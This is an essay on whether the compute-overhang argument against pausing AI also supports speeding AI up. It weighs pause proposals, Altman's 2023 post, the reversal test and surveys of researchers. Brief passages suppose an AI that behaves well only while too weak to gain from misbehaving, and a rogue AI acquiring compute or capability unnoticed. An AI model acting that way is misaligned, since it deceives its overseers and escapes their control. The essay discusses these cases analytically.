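# Would the compute overhang argument against pausing AI also justify speeding AI up?

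## What a compute overhang is and how it is used against a pause

A compute overhang, also called a hardware overhang, is computing power that developers have not yet used for their most capable AI systems, so the abilities of those systems could jump once someone uses it. The idea comes up mostly in the debate over whether companies or governments should pause AI development. Some people who worry about a catastrophe from advanced AI nonetheless oppose a pause, because they expect chips and know-how to pile up during it and developers to use them all at once when it ends. Critics of this overhang argument object that the same reasoning, if it were sound, would recommend building AI faster than now, a conclusion that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came close to accepting in 2023. Whether the objection works depends on what the argument assumes.

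### Compute, and doing more with less of it

Compute means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. To train a model, a developer runs an enormous number of arithmetic operations that set the model's internal numbers. The total number of operations is the model's training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference, and each use takes far less compute than training.

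In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides a fast-growing supply of chips among serving customers, research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer. Gan cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

Algorithmic progress means getting the same result with less compute. If researchers find a training method that needs a tenth of the operations, a laboratory can train as though it had ten times as many chips. If its stock of chips has also grown tenfold, its effective compute is a hundred times greater. A limit on chips therefore doesn't stop progress from better algorithms.

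### Three things called overhang

The term has no agreed definition. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports asking friends what "hardware overhang" meant and most often hearing that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. It treats this definition as useless, with some reason. Very little hardware would be enough given arbitrarily good methods, so a claim about hardware means little unless it specifies the methods.

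The sense of "overhang" that matters most for a pause is spare compute for larger training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by Zach Stein-Perlman, defines an overhang by how much more capable leading laboratories could quickly make their systems, chiefly through larger training runs, if they chose to and no rule prevented it. Stein-Perlman measures it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. If the largest run so far took 2 × 10^25 operations and a laboratory could promptly carry out one of 10^28, the ratio is 500 and the overhang is about 2.7 orders of magnitude. Because the definition covers only what laboratories could do quickly, chips that a laboratory owns but could not yet combine in one productive run do not count.

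Other writers use the term for spare compute that could run many copies of a model. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a case where enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when someone works out the software, so a great many systems appear soon after the first. In the opposite case, the software comes first and is expensive to run, so powerful AI stays rare for a while. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run. On those figures, the chips that trained it could have run about 1,250 copies. The same reader expected the mismatch to grow, since a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. This kind of overhang can arise without a pause, but a pause would enlarge it if chip factories kept working.

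A third usage refers to abilities that existing models have but nobody has yet drawn out. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, list several ways to get more from a model without training a better one: letting it compute for longer on each problem, adding tools and supporting software, or giving it restricted assets such as classified data. In one of their examples, a small open model matched a larger OpenAI reasoning model by using more compute to answer. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that companies move on to the next generation of models before they understand the current one, and so leave a good deal of ability unused. How much is unused is disputed. One commenter there thought the amount had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, and guessed that spending heavily on inference might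 bring abilities forward by 6 to 12 months.

During a ban on training, people could still draw untapped abilities out of existing models, so some progress would continue. The overhang argument, however, is mainly about the compute that the ban would leave idle. (OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* (2026) uses a similar phrase for something else, the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them.)

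### Pause, halt, slowdown and takeoff

A pause is a temporary stop to the development of more capable AI. A halt has no scheduled end and lasts unless someone establishes that it is safe to continue. In a slowdown, progress continues at a lower rate.

All three have advocates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt, in which states would put off AI far beyond human ability until they had proper safeguards, potentially for decades. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants capabilities to advance at a pace that lets work on risk keep up, but he regards stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes those words and disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the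 Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international slowdown. The policy writer Anton Leicht is closer to Amodei. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht argues that halting progress and then resuming it from a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers to adjust the speed as conditions require.

The overhang argument applies most strongly to a pause, because a pause by definition ends, and developers can then use whatever compute has accumulated. A halt may never end, and under a slowdown developers keep using some of the new chips as they arrive, so fewer accumulate.

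Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It can be slow or fast and, separately, smooth or abrupt, so a three-year takeoff might still contain one sudden leap. Authors disagree about when it begins, and some include the acceleration before AI reaches human level. Gan counts from the point when AI fully automates software engineering, and uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that, if nobody slows down, AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks 18 months later.

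### The argument step by step

Suppose a policy took effect tomorrow that banned all progress in AI capabilities, anywhere in the world, for five years, and then lapsed completely. Hardware would go on improving. When the ban ended, developers could at once train systems with far more compute than anyone had used before. Capabilities would then rise extremely fast, or simply jump, until they were back on their old trend. If usable compute went on doubling every six months throughout, five years would bring ten doublings, a factor of about 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. The case against such a ban has five premises:

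1. The inputs to AI, chips above all, keep growing during the pause.
2. The pause ends.
3. Developers then use the accumulated inputs quickly, and capabilities climb back towards where they would have been.
4. Abrupt progress is more dangerous than gradual progress.
5. This added danger exceeds the benefit of the time gained.

If all five hold, the pause leaves the world less safe than no pause would have.

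Gan assumes, rather than shows, that the inputs keep growing (premise 1). In Gan's companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), installed compute grows whatever a laboratory does. In some proposals the growth is deliberate. Under the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China would pause software progress from about 2030 while they built up compute, partly because that compute could help with safety work. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) puts the growth at about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down, AI systems that improve AI could use all of that compute, and the resulting intelligence explosion would be much faster than the one the plan was meant to prevent.

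Methods might improve too, even under tight limits on chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many of a catalogue of past innovations researchers could have developed under various compute caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half. However, *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2023) points out that a pause would reduce demand for nearly every input, including chip production, research and new recruits.

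The next two premises must both be true. For rapid progress later, Stein-Perlman requires that the restriction suddenly end, through repeal or evasion, and that progress can largely catch up to where it would have been. If nobody can evade a ceiling on training runs and nobody removes it, there may be a huge overhang on paper, but the overhang won't affect what developers build.

Gan's model shows what catching up could look like. In its main scenario compute doubles every six months, and four times the research compute doubles the speed of research. For a model of given ability, then, research speed doubles every twelve months. Let a laboratory pause for the first twelve months of the 18-month takeoff and then go back to its usual allocation of chips. The month T in which it finishes solves

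2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 1,

where the added 1 stands for the research that the pause gave up. T comes to about 23. Without any catching up it would have been 30. A year's pause has delayed the end by some five months, and a climb that would have taken 18 months takes about 11.

The claim that this compression is harmful needs a separate argument (premise 4). The usual one is that safety researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous ones, and a rapid climb leaves them little time with each. Society also has less time to adapt to one level of ability before the next arrives. In Gan's model, however, catching up quickly can also reduce risk. The model separates the danger of having a model of a given strength in the world, which builds up month by month, from the danger of taking the next step up, which depends on how far capabilities move. A laboratory that catches up quickly spends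 fewer months with strong and poorly understood models. In the scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. This result assumes, as Gan notes, that the danger of stepping up rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply, a rapid catch-up can add risk, which Gan writes is the overhang worry.

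The last premise, which people who use the argument often leave unstated, is that a pause does more harm by causing a later jump in capability than good by delaying it. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* represents capability as a score from 0 to 10. The score can rise by one point in each of ten periods, or stay at 0 for nine periods and rise by ten points in the last. The steady path gives researchers more time with powerful models, provided that the danger begins at 10 and not at 7 or 2, that the sudden rise reaches the full ten points, and that work on weaker models teaches researchers something about dangerous ones. Even then, losing that time has to matter more than the delay. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* describes this as a second-order effect of the pause exceeding its first-order effect, which happens but should not be presumed.

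### Three strengths of the claim

People who cite the overhang as a reason for caution about a pause may be making different claims. The strongest is that a pause does net harm. A weaker one, which *Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes from it, is that a pause helps less than a simple estimate suggests. Which claim holds depends on how much risk the overhang adds. Suppose a year's delay would cut the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points without an overhang. If the overhang adds back two points, the pause still cuts the risk by three, but if it adds seven, the pause raises the risk by two.

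A still weaker claim is that an overhang is one risk of a pause among several. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) thinks the case for being able to restrain AI development is quite strong, but he lists overhangs among the ways restraint could go wrong. He worries more about concentration of power and losing ground to authoritarian states. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview with the philosopher, has a similar list: a moratorium could provoke a backlash, let compute accumulate, or leave many developers just below the threshold and ready to race.

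The objection that the overhang argument would also justify speeding AI up applies in full only to the claim that a pause does net harm. Someone who thinks delay makes the world less safe because compute goes unused in the meantime has to explain why using it sooner would not make the world safer. Someone who thinks the overhang only reduces a pause's benefit, from five points to three, does not have to explain this and can oppose acceleration because it leaves less time. The objection is not a problem for Carlsmith or Ord either, since they can count the overhang as a drawback of stopping without supposing that it decides whether to stop.

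## The objection: if slowing down is dangerous, speeding up should be safer

Advocates of a pause can begin by granting the overhang argument, which holds that a pause does more harm than good because it lets dangerous unused compute pile up. Some compute is already unused, since laboratories do not always carry out the largest training run they could. Suppose the largest run a laboratory could promptly manage is eight times the largest so far, and a slowdown would raise that ratio to sixteen. If the increase makes the world less safe, then lowering the ratio from eight to four should make it safer, and the quickest way to lower it is to train a bigger model soon.

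The same reasoning would count against most safety measures that cause delays. Licensing, tests before release and promises to stop at signs of danger can all leave compute idle for a while. In *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a 2023 debate on pausing AI, Scott Alexander notes that OpenAI and an earlier incarnation of DeepMind had promised to spend some of their lead on safety when the time came. Someone who cites the overhang against a pause today but welcomes such promises has to explain why compute that piles up later would do less harm.

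### The argument in steps

The objection is a reductio ad absurdum, in which one assumes a claim, derives something unacceptable from it and concludes that the claim is false:

1. Suppose that slowing AI down makes a catastrophe more likely on balance, because compute piles up and later progress is faster or more abrupt.
2. If going slower than now makes a catastrophe more likely, going faster than now makes it less likely.
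3. So going faster than now would make a catastrophe less likely.
4. But going faster than now would not make a catastrophe less likely.
5. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 2 assumes that speed affects risk in the same direction above and below the present pace, which isn't logically guaranteed. The step is easy to miss because "if slower is worse, faster is better" sounds obvious. A car driving at half the speed of motorway traffic is more likely to cause a crash, but its driver would not be safer at twice the speed of the traffic.

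The case for step 2 is stronger if a burst of progress now would slow progress later. Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts dislikes an overhang because it leads to faster progress, which seems bad for safety. That reason alone counts against acceleration as well as against a pause, since each involves a period of fast progress. Objecting to the pause in particular requires the further claim that fast progress does more harm late, when models are close to the dangerous ones, than it does early. Anyone who believes that should be glad to exchange fast progress now for slow progress later.

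Katja Grace describes such an exchange in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). If progress is limited by something like the money available for hardware, pushing ahead now forces a slower pace later. Powerful AI would arrive at the same time, but researchers would have informative models for more of the time before then. Grace finds this plausible but thinks it could also plausibly be wrong. Someone who rejects both a pause and acceleration can reply that a burst now would bring everything forward without slowing progress later. Step 2 therefore depends on what actually limits progress.

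Even if step 2 holds, "speed AI up" only loosely describes what follows. Developers can shrink an overhang by training larger models or by having fewer chips. Michael Dickens (2024), in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, thinks with 75% confidence that both sides of the debate should regard slower hardware progress as good or at least neutral. He is 90% confident that people who want to advance AI to avoid an overhang should want companies to stop looking for better algorithms, because stopping that search leaves no hardware idle. Better algorithms would, if anything, make idle chips more useful. Someone who cared only about the overhang would want developers to train larger models sooner with existing methods while chip production slowed, which is neither a pause nor what AI companies do.

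Dickens makes a similar argument, but he starts with people who use the overhang to defend building AI faster and derives conclusions they would not accept. The campaign group PauseAI responds to the overhang differently. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes an estimate by Nora Belrose, a critic of a pause, who assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. On that assumption, a ban that left hardware research alone would end with chips at least 16 times better after ten years and 256 times better after twenty. PauseAI calls this "a serious concern", but adds that there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely. It proposes pausing the relevant hardware improvements too, and allowing development to resume only when developers know how to build safe AI. If that worked, little compute would pile up and no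 sudden rush would follow, so PauseAI would not need the reductio.

### Three versions of the objection

The numbered argument is the most ambitious version. If steps 2 and 4 are both true, the overhang argument is unsound. But it refutes only people who think the overhang by itself makes a pause harmful, and many critics have other reasons. In the 2023 debate Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories would appear, that the least careful researchers would work for laboratories in countries without a pause, and that governments would quarrel over when to lift it. These problems are not reasons to build AI faster and have little to do with unused compute, so an advocate of a halt can ask Belrose whether the overhang alone would be enough reason to reject a treaty that every country obeyed. The reductio applies only to critics who say yes.

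A more modest version of the objection is only that anyone who thinks both slower and faster progress would be more dangerous than the present pace should explain what is good about that pace. This version doesn't depend on step 2 or step 4, and it leaves open whether the view is right. Some people do hold something like this view. Astral Codex Ten sums up Belrose's case against any pause as the view that "maybe we should stick with the current rate of progress".

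Some critics turn to the motives of the people who use the argument. Dickens is 95% confident that Sam Altman was disingenuous in citing the overhang, because Altman also wanted to fund more hardware. Dickens makes a similar comparison between words and conduct with a neighbouring argument, that companies must build the strongest models in order to learn how to make them safe. A company that believed this, he writes, would:

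- stop after each new model and learn everything it could from it;
- publish a report on how a stronger model would help;
- resume only once outside reviewers broadly agreed that the report was reasonable.

This charge requires evidence that particular people repeatedly use the argument selectively. Such evidence would be a reason to trust those people less, but we would learn little about the overhang from it, since an insincere person can give a sound argument. Selective use can also have an innocent explanation. People usually argue against current proposals, and in 2023 campaigners were calling for a pause. Someone who wrote about the overhang that year without mentioning acceleration may not have been asked about it.

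### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed a general form of the demand for an explanation in *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper on human enhancement. Many people thought that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, yet hardly any of them wanted to lower it. Bostrom and Ord suspected status quo bias, a bias in favour of things as they are. Under their test, someone who thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction considers changing it in the other. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why no change could improve matters. If they can't, they have reason to suspect themselves of status quo bias.

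The test suits the pace of AI well. That pace depends on how much investors will spend, how many chips factories can make and how hard companies compete. Nobody chose it to minimise the chance of a catastrophe, so it would be a coincidence if it were the safest one. No process has tuned it in the way that evolution may have brought human traits close to their best values. Bostrom and Ord consider that possibility as a reply to the test when it is applied to human traits. The pace of AI also changes from year to year, so anyone who always thinks the current pace is best has endorsed several different paces.

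One standard reply is that changing the pace of AI development causes problems of its own. Governments would have to agree on a pause, enforce it and later lift it, and Belrose lists ways each stage might go wrong. Even if a slower pace would have been safer had it come about by itself, it might not be worth imposing. Bostrom and Ord accept that such transition problems can matter, but observe that they may occur only once while the benefits last. A pause does worse than a permanent change in this respect, because it causes disruption both when it is imposed and when it is lifted. The reply therefore has some force against a pause, but it justifies the present pace by the difficulty of enforcement rather than by the overhang.

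Bostrom and Ord designed a second test, the double reversal test, to check whether a person opposes a change because of the disruption it would bring. It might be adapted to AI as follows. Suppose a court ruling on training data is about to slow AI development by a third, while chip factories carry on as before. The government could maintain the current pace by opening its own data to developers, and a person who fears an overhang should be inclined to support this. Some years later, a higher court overturns the ruling. With the government's data still open, AI would now advance much faster than the old pace. Should the government withdraw the data? If the person says no, they accept the faster pace and have less reason to resist it today. If they say yes, they think the old pace was better in itself and still need to explain why.

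Someone might object to both pausing and accelerating because progress should be steady, and a pause would be followed by a rush. That view is coherent, but it doesn't show that the present speed is best. If chip-making, research and training all slowed down together and gradually, progress would be just as steady as it is now and much less compute would pile up. Someone who values steadiness should therefore oppose sudden and lopsided slowdowns, but not a gradual one across all three.

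Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He also thinks that if nobody ever builds advanced AI, humanity is more likely than not to be dead or in steep decline for other reasons within a hundred years. Someone with those beliefs will want AI to arrive eventually, but not too recklessly. This only places the best pace somewhere between never and as fast as possible. Alexander doesn't conclude that the present pace is best, and he thinks short, carefully designed pauses could improve the odds a good deal.

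The most promising reply is that the effects of a pause and a speed-up may not be symmetrical. Developers might make up much of the time lost in a pause but keep most of the time gained in a speed-up. Both changes could then do harm whatever the starting pace, so the reply doesn't require the present pace to be especially good. Whether the effects differ in this way depends on quantities that people can try to estimate, and the reversal test is useful mainly because it makes people name them.

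### Who has to prove what

Some advocates of slowing down argue that, until those estimates exist, people who cite the overhang bear the burden of proof. RobertM's *Against “argument from overhang risk”* presumes that the direct effect of a pause, which is to gain time, outweighs the overhang. The same presumption counts against acceleration, because its direct effect is to lose time. The presumption therefore gives a reason to treat slowing down and speeding up differently, as the reversal test requires, but that reason favours slowing down.

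RobertM thinks that even if safety researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous ones, the presumption holds unless the rebound after a pause is so fast that safety research is further behind when AI reaches a given level of ability than it would have been without the pause. RobertM disputes that the rebound would be that fast. The presumption is only a starting point for people who have not yet looked at a particular policy. A ten-year ban on large training runs that left chip-making alone could well defeat it, but a six-month ban probably could not.

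Grace distinguishes actions that are good on almost any view from actions that are good only if a specific, elaborate theory is right, and terrible if it is wrong. She puts slowing dangerous technology in the first group and speeding up an arms race in the second. She argues that the less thought people have given to a question, the more they should stick to the first group. Her analogy is taking out a large loan for a fancy car, which is usually a mistake. Someone who has only just thought of it should not do it, though someone who has thought about it for a month may know that theirs is the rare good case. Racing to avoid an overhang belongs in the second group because it only brings the danger closer unless the overhang argument is right about the danger of a later rush and hurrying now would prevent that rush.

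Still, this will not persuade someone who thinks an overhang could be catastrophic, since for them a pause is also terrible if the theory behind it is wrong. Grace's weak guess is that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited, so they count a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all. It is easy to make that mistake with overhangs by going from "developers would catch up somewhat" to "developers would catch up completely".

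Opponents of a pause have their own presumption, which is that whoever wants to stop a new technology should make the case, because governments let most of them go ahead. Grace answers that restraint is more common than people suppose. She cites the US drug regulator's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year, and the moratorium that early recombinant DNA researchers organised on their own work. Holly Elmore, who runs the US side of PauseAI, would reverse the burden of proof. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she rejects the idea that people may build whatever they like until someone produces an overwhelming reason to stop them. She argues that governments should tell developers to stop, and that developers should continue only once it is clear they can do so safely. How natural each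 of these presumptions seems depends largely on how dangerous one already thinks AI is, so none of them is likely to convert an opponent.

### Do researchers reject acceleration?

Step 4 of the reductio is that speeding AI up would not make a catastrophe less likely. Advocates of a pause can defend this step by appealing to authority, since most safety researchers are thought to oppose speeding up.

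AI researchers in general have no majority for either slowing down or speeding up. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change of speed affected all projects equally. About 5% chose much slower, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster, so slightly more people wanted acceleration than a slowdown. The survey dates from late 2023, and opinion may have changed since. It also covered the whole field, where most people do not work on safety.

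The evidence about safety researchers is thinner. Grace wrote in 2022 that not actively speeding AI up was a popular policy among people worried about extinction from AI, but that they had mostly dismissed actively slowing it down. She stressed that this was her impression from one corner of a large community. Everyone who took part in the 2023 debate thought AI was dangerous. Alexander sorted their views into five positions, from a total stop to no pause at all, and none of them was to go faster. But the group was small, and the organisers had invited them to discuss pausing. The premise is therefore plausible but not well established.

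Even a solid majority against acceleration would not show much about whether researchers are inconsistent, because those who reject acceleration might also reject the overhang argument. A survey would have to ask each person about both. If 50% rejected acceleration and 50% thought the overhang made a pause harmful, the two groups might not overlap at all. If both figures were 60%, at least 20% of respondents would hold both views and would need to explain why.

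A reductio also won't persuade someone who accepts its conclusion. Grace lists the view that fast progress is better for safety among the opinions she had heard. People who believe this can agree with the first three steps and take them as a reason to hurry. Changing their minds requires arguing for step 4 directly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want AI development halted, discuss the overhang as an argument for racing in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say some people who worried about AI wanted to advance it as quickly as possible, so that the smartest systems would always need most of the world's computing hardware and no single breakthrough could release thousands of powerful AIs at once. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that racing would be suicidal, but they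 do not accuse critics of a pause of inconsistency.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that intelligence grows smoothly enough for the plan to work. They also point out that the chips used for a training run can afterwards run many copies of the model, so a developer who always trained the biggest possible model would create an overhang of copies each time. And they deny that a quick succession of stronger models would teach people how to make AI safe. Developers grow these systems by training rather than designing them piece by piece, and nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers intended. Building more of them as early as possible does nothing to solve that problem, so they call the case for racing "practically a non sequitur".

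They add that Altman used the argument in 2023 as an excuse to rush, and that his later drive to build more computing hardware showed it was hollow. They advise judging such arguments on their merits, without giving them extra weight because an executive made them. On the merits, the point about copies is strong against anyone who hopes that racing would remove overhangs altogether. The point about learning is more disputable, because it rests on their view that a solution is still far off. Someone who thinks that safety researchers quickly learn a great deal from each new model has no reason to accept it.

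## Those who accept the conclusion and favour moving fast now

Some people who fear an overhang also want powerful AI to arrive soon, so they can accept that the argument favours speeding up. The best-known statement of this view is in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post by Sam Altman that OpenAI published in February 2023. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that is generally smarter than humans.) A thread on the forum LessWrong, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, reproduces the passage on speed, which describes four possible futures in which AGI comes soon or late and the takeoff after it is slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" was the one in which AGI comes soon and takes off slowly. He thought an early date would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would probably make takeoff slower, because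 there would be "less of a compute overhang".

Altman's ranking of futures is not itself a policy, but the rest of the post gives some idea of the policy he had in mind. OpenAI would release increasingly powerful systems so that people could adjust gradually. Altman expected the last stages of the transition to go quickly even if it began slowly. He thought developers would probably have to slow down together at critical junctures, and that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit how fast their training compute grew. The plan, then, was to move quickly at first and slowly near the end, which is the exchange of fast progress now for slower progress later that Katja Grace described.

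One commenter in the LessWrong thread could not see why reaching AGI early should mean a smaller overhang. The commenter reasoned that if AGI came within a few years, developers would not yet have scaled up training as far as money and chip factories allowed, so the unused compute would be large. Another commenter thought Altman was imagining a world where everyone put off work on AGI for ten years, after which AGI could probably run on a small cluster of machines, or even a laptop.

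The first commenter then pointed out that "AGI in ten years" covers two cases. Researchers might need ten years of continuous work because AGI is hard to build, or they might stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. A great deal of unused compute accumulates in the second case, but little does in the first if developers keep training the largest models they can. Altman's claim is therefore more convincing about the effect of interrupting development than about the effect of AGI arriving late.

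### From a small overhang to an early arrival

Altman's passage is short, and the case for moving fast needs more than it supplies. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A gradual takeoff is safer than an abrupt one.
2. AI that arrives soon is more likely to take off gradually.
3. A year of late time, when models much stronger than today's exist, does more for safety than a year of early time.
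4. So a leading developer may do well to put spare compute to work now, even if this brings forward the date at which AI can cause a catastrophe.

The first step is the least controversial. A safety method that works on one generation of models has a fair chance of working on the next if the next is only somewhat stronger. Laboratories also hope to use each generation to help make its successor safe. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a plan to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do the right thing by human standards. A big enough jump between generations would leave the older models unable to help make the newer ones safe. A drawback of a gradual takeoff is that it gives more companies time to build strong models of their own.

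For the second step, supporters rely partly on the overhang. When the largest training runs already strain a developer's budget, nobody can suddenly carry out one a thousand times larger, as somebody might after years of cheaper chips. Supporters also give a political reason. In 2023 only a handful of companies could train the strongest models, and most of them professed some concern about the risks. A small group of worried companies might agree to slow down together more readily than a larger, more varied group. This political reason doesn't depend on compute, and it weakens as more companies catch up.

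Scott Alexander illustrates the third step in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, his Astral Codex Ten response to Altman's post. Someone who studied the safety of industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about today's AI. Researchers in 2023 could study how to keep a chatbot from saying bad things, but not how to keep an AGI from inventing superweapons, because no such AGI existed. If this is right, researchers should want as much of their time as possible to come late. How much more useful late time is than early time remains an open question. If it is no more useful, bringing the arrival date forward would only reduce the time available.

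The fourth step applies to releases as well as training. If a company builds a strong model and withholds it, a competitor will probably release something similar before long, and the public will then face a larger jump in capability than if the first company had released its model promptly. On this reasoning, a company that is fairly confident a model is safe makes the world safer by releasing it.

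Even if all four steps hold, they show only that an early, gradual arrival is the best available future, and that future could still be terrible. The case for moving fast also assumes that people can learn to control AI much smarter than themselves in the time a gradual takeoff provides, and facts about compute are no evidence either way.

Alexander guesses at a fuller version of the compute argument, though he had not asked OpenAI whether anyone there believed it. If people could cope with an AI with an IQ of 200 but not one with an IQ of 1,000, they would want as much time as possible between the two. If researchers do a lot of work now, they will find most of the easy improvements in method, and after that only more compute will make models much stronger. Compute grows slowly and visibly. A developer that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion, and someone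 would notice if terrorists or a rogue AI placed an order that large. If researchers do little work now, the easy improvements will remain undiscovered until an AI with an IQ of 200 finds them and reaches 1,000 without anyone noticing.

Michael Dickens thinks a fear of overhangs leads to the opposite advice, which is to stop looking for better algorithms. He was considering idle chips, which better algorithms make more dangerous. In Alexander's version, the danger is a stock of undiscovered algorithms, and the remedy is to discover them early. Both stocks could exist at once, and reducing one makes the other more potent. Someone who wants to race to avoid an overhang therefore has to say which will matter more near the end.

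A person can find the reasoning coherent and still reject its conclusion. Much depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and on whether some leaps in ability will happen whatever developers do. It also matters whether governments could slow AI without letting compute accumulate, and whether spare compute would grow or shrink if they did nothing. The answer also depends on whether today's developers are more careful than those who would replace them, and on whether companies and governments would respond to an alarming test result by stopping together or would argue about it and carry on.

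### Who controls the speed of takeoff

A company can decide how much to spend on training and when to release a model. It has far less control over whether AI that can do AI research will improve itself over months or over years, because that depends largely on the technology. A company that speeds up is therefore fairly sure to shorten the time before such AI arrives, and can only hope to gain more time afterwards.

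The date when very powerful AI arrives does not by itself determine how abrupt takeoff is. If all the technical progress of the next fifty years, in chips and everything else, arrived tonight, very powerful AI would exist almost immediately, and takeoff would be as abrupt as it could be. If everyone on Earth, including chip engineers, slept for twenty years and then went back to work, AI would arrive twenty years later, but takeoff would be no faster than it would have been otherwise.

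The effect of speeding up AI depends on which input is scarce near the end. If it is chips, speeding up everything except chip production puts existing chips to use and makes takeoff more gradual, while speeding up chip production makes it more abrupt. If it is an idea nobody has had yet, takeoff begins when somebody has it. Racing to train larger models beforehand then does little to slow takeoff, and it leaves big data centres on which to try the idea.

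Supporters of speed can answer that some influence over takeoff is better than none. Suppose there is an even chance that the technology itself determines the speed of takeoff, in which case hurrying raises the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. Otherwise, spare compute determines the speed, and hurrying lowers the risk by six points. On average, hurrying then lowers the risk by two points, even though it may well do harm. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks uncertainty alone rules out racing. However, the figures are invented, and someone who thinks a solution to alignment is a long way off would make the two-point increase much larger.

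Alexander doubts that the exchange works in practice. Besides the compute argument, he describes one about competition. If careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones, they can use up that lead whenever they like by slowing down. They should go at full speed until dangerous models are close and slow down then, when two extra years of safety research would be worth most. But this plan only works if they keep their lead until then. DeepMind once thought it was establishing a lead, and OpenAI caught up. A few months after OpenAI's language models appeared, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and small companies soon matched its image generator. Alexander thinks this research moved everybody forward together and left nobody with a commanding lead.

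Alexander roughly estimates how much time could be lost. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031, which would cut the time left for alignment research from twenty years to eight. He thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. Even so, a plan that gives up several years early on has to gain a good deal of time later to be worthwhile.

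Alexander also considers the argument that a frightening incident, such as an AI killing several people with a drone, would finally bring a serious response from governments and top scientists. The response might do some good if the incident came five years before the most dangerous systems, but five months would probably be too short. This is another reason to want a long late period, which moving fast now might provide. The argument also assumes that governments would react sensibly, and Alexander worries that they might ignore the incident or make matters worse. Each of these arguments depends on many things going right later. For example, companies that raced at first would have to show great restraint when they had the most to lose by it. If anyone failed to do their part, the early time would have been given up without gaining useful time later.

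OpenAI's conduct in 2023 only partly fitted its reasoning. Altman argued in his post for letting society adapt to each system in turn. Alexander observes that following this argument would mean a long wait after each model, and Dickens thinks a sincere company would do much the same. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. A defender can say that waiting between releases would let compute pile up, but then the fear of an overhang has to justify the pace without the appeal to gradual adaptation. A commenter on LessWrong noticed that OpenAI had also moved more slowly than its reasoning implied. In its own paper on GPT-4, OpenAI described postponing the release to accelerate the field less, which is odd for a company that thinks an early arrival is safer.

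It is also doubtful that weak systems teach people much about strong ones. Using chatbots helps schools and employers adapt to them, but it may not prepare anyone for a system that behaves well only while it is too weak to gain from behaving badly. Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This is a reason to give safety researchers access to the best models, but not necessarily to replace those models as quickly as possible. Researchers may have years of work to do on existing models, for instance in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Alignment researchers told Alexander that they already had as much work as they could handle. One said the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

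### Whether racing uses up spare compute or creates more

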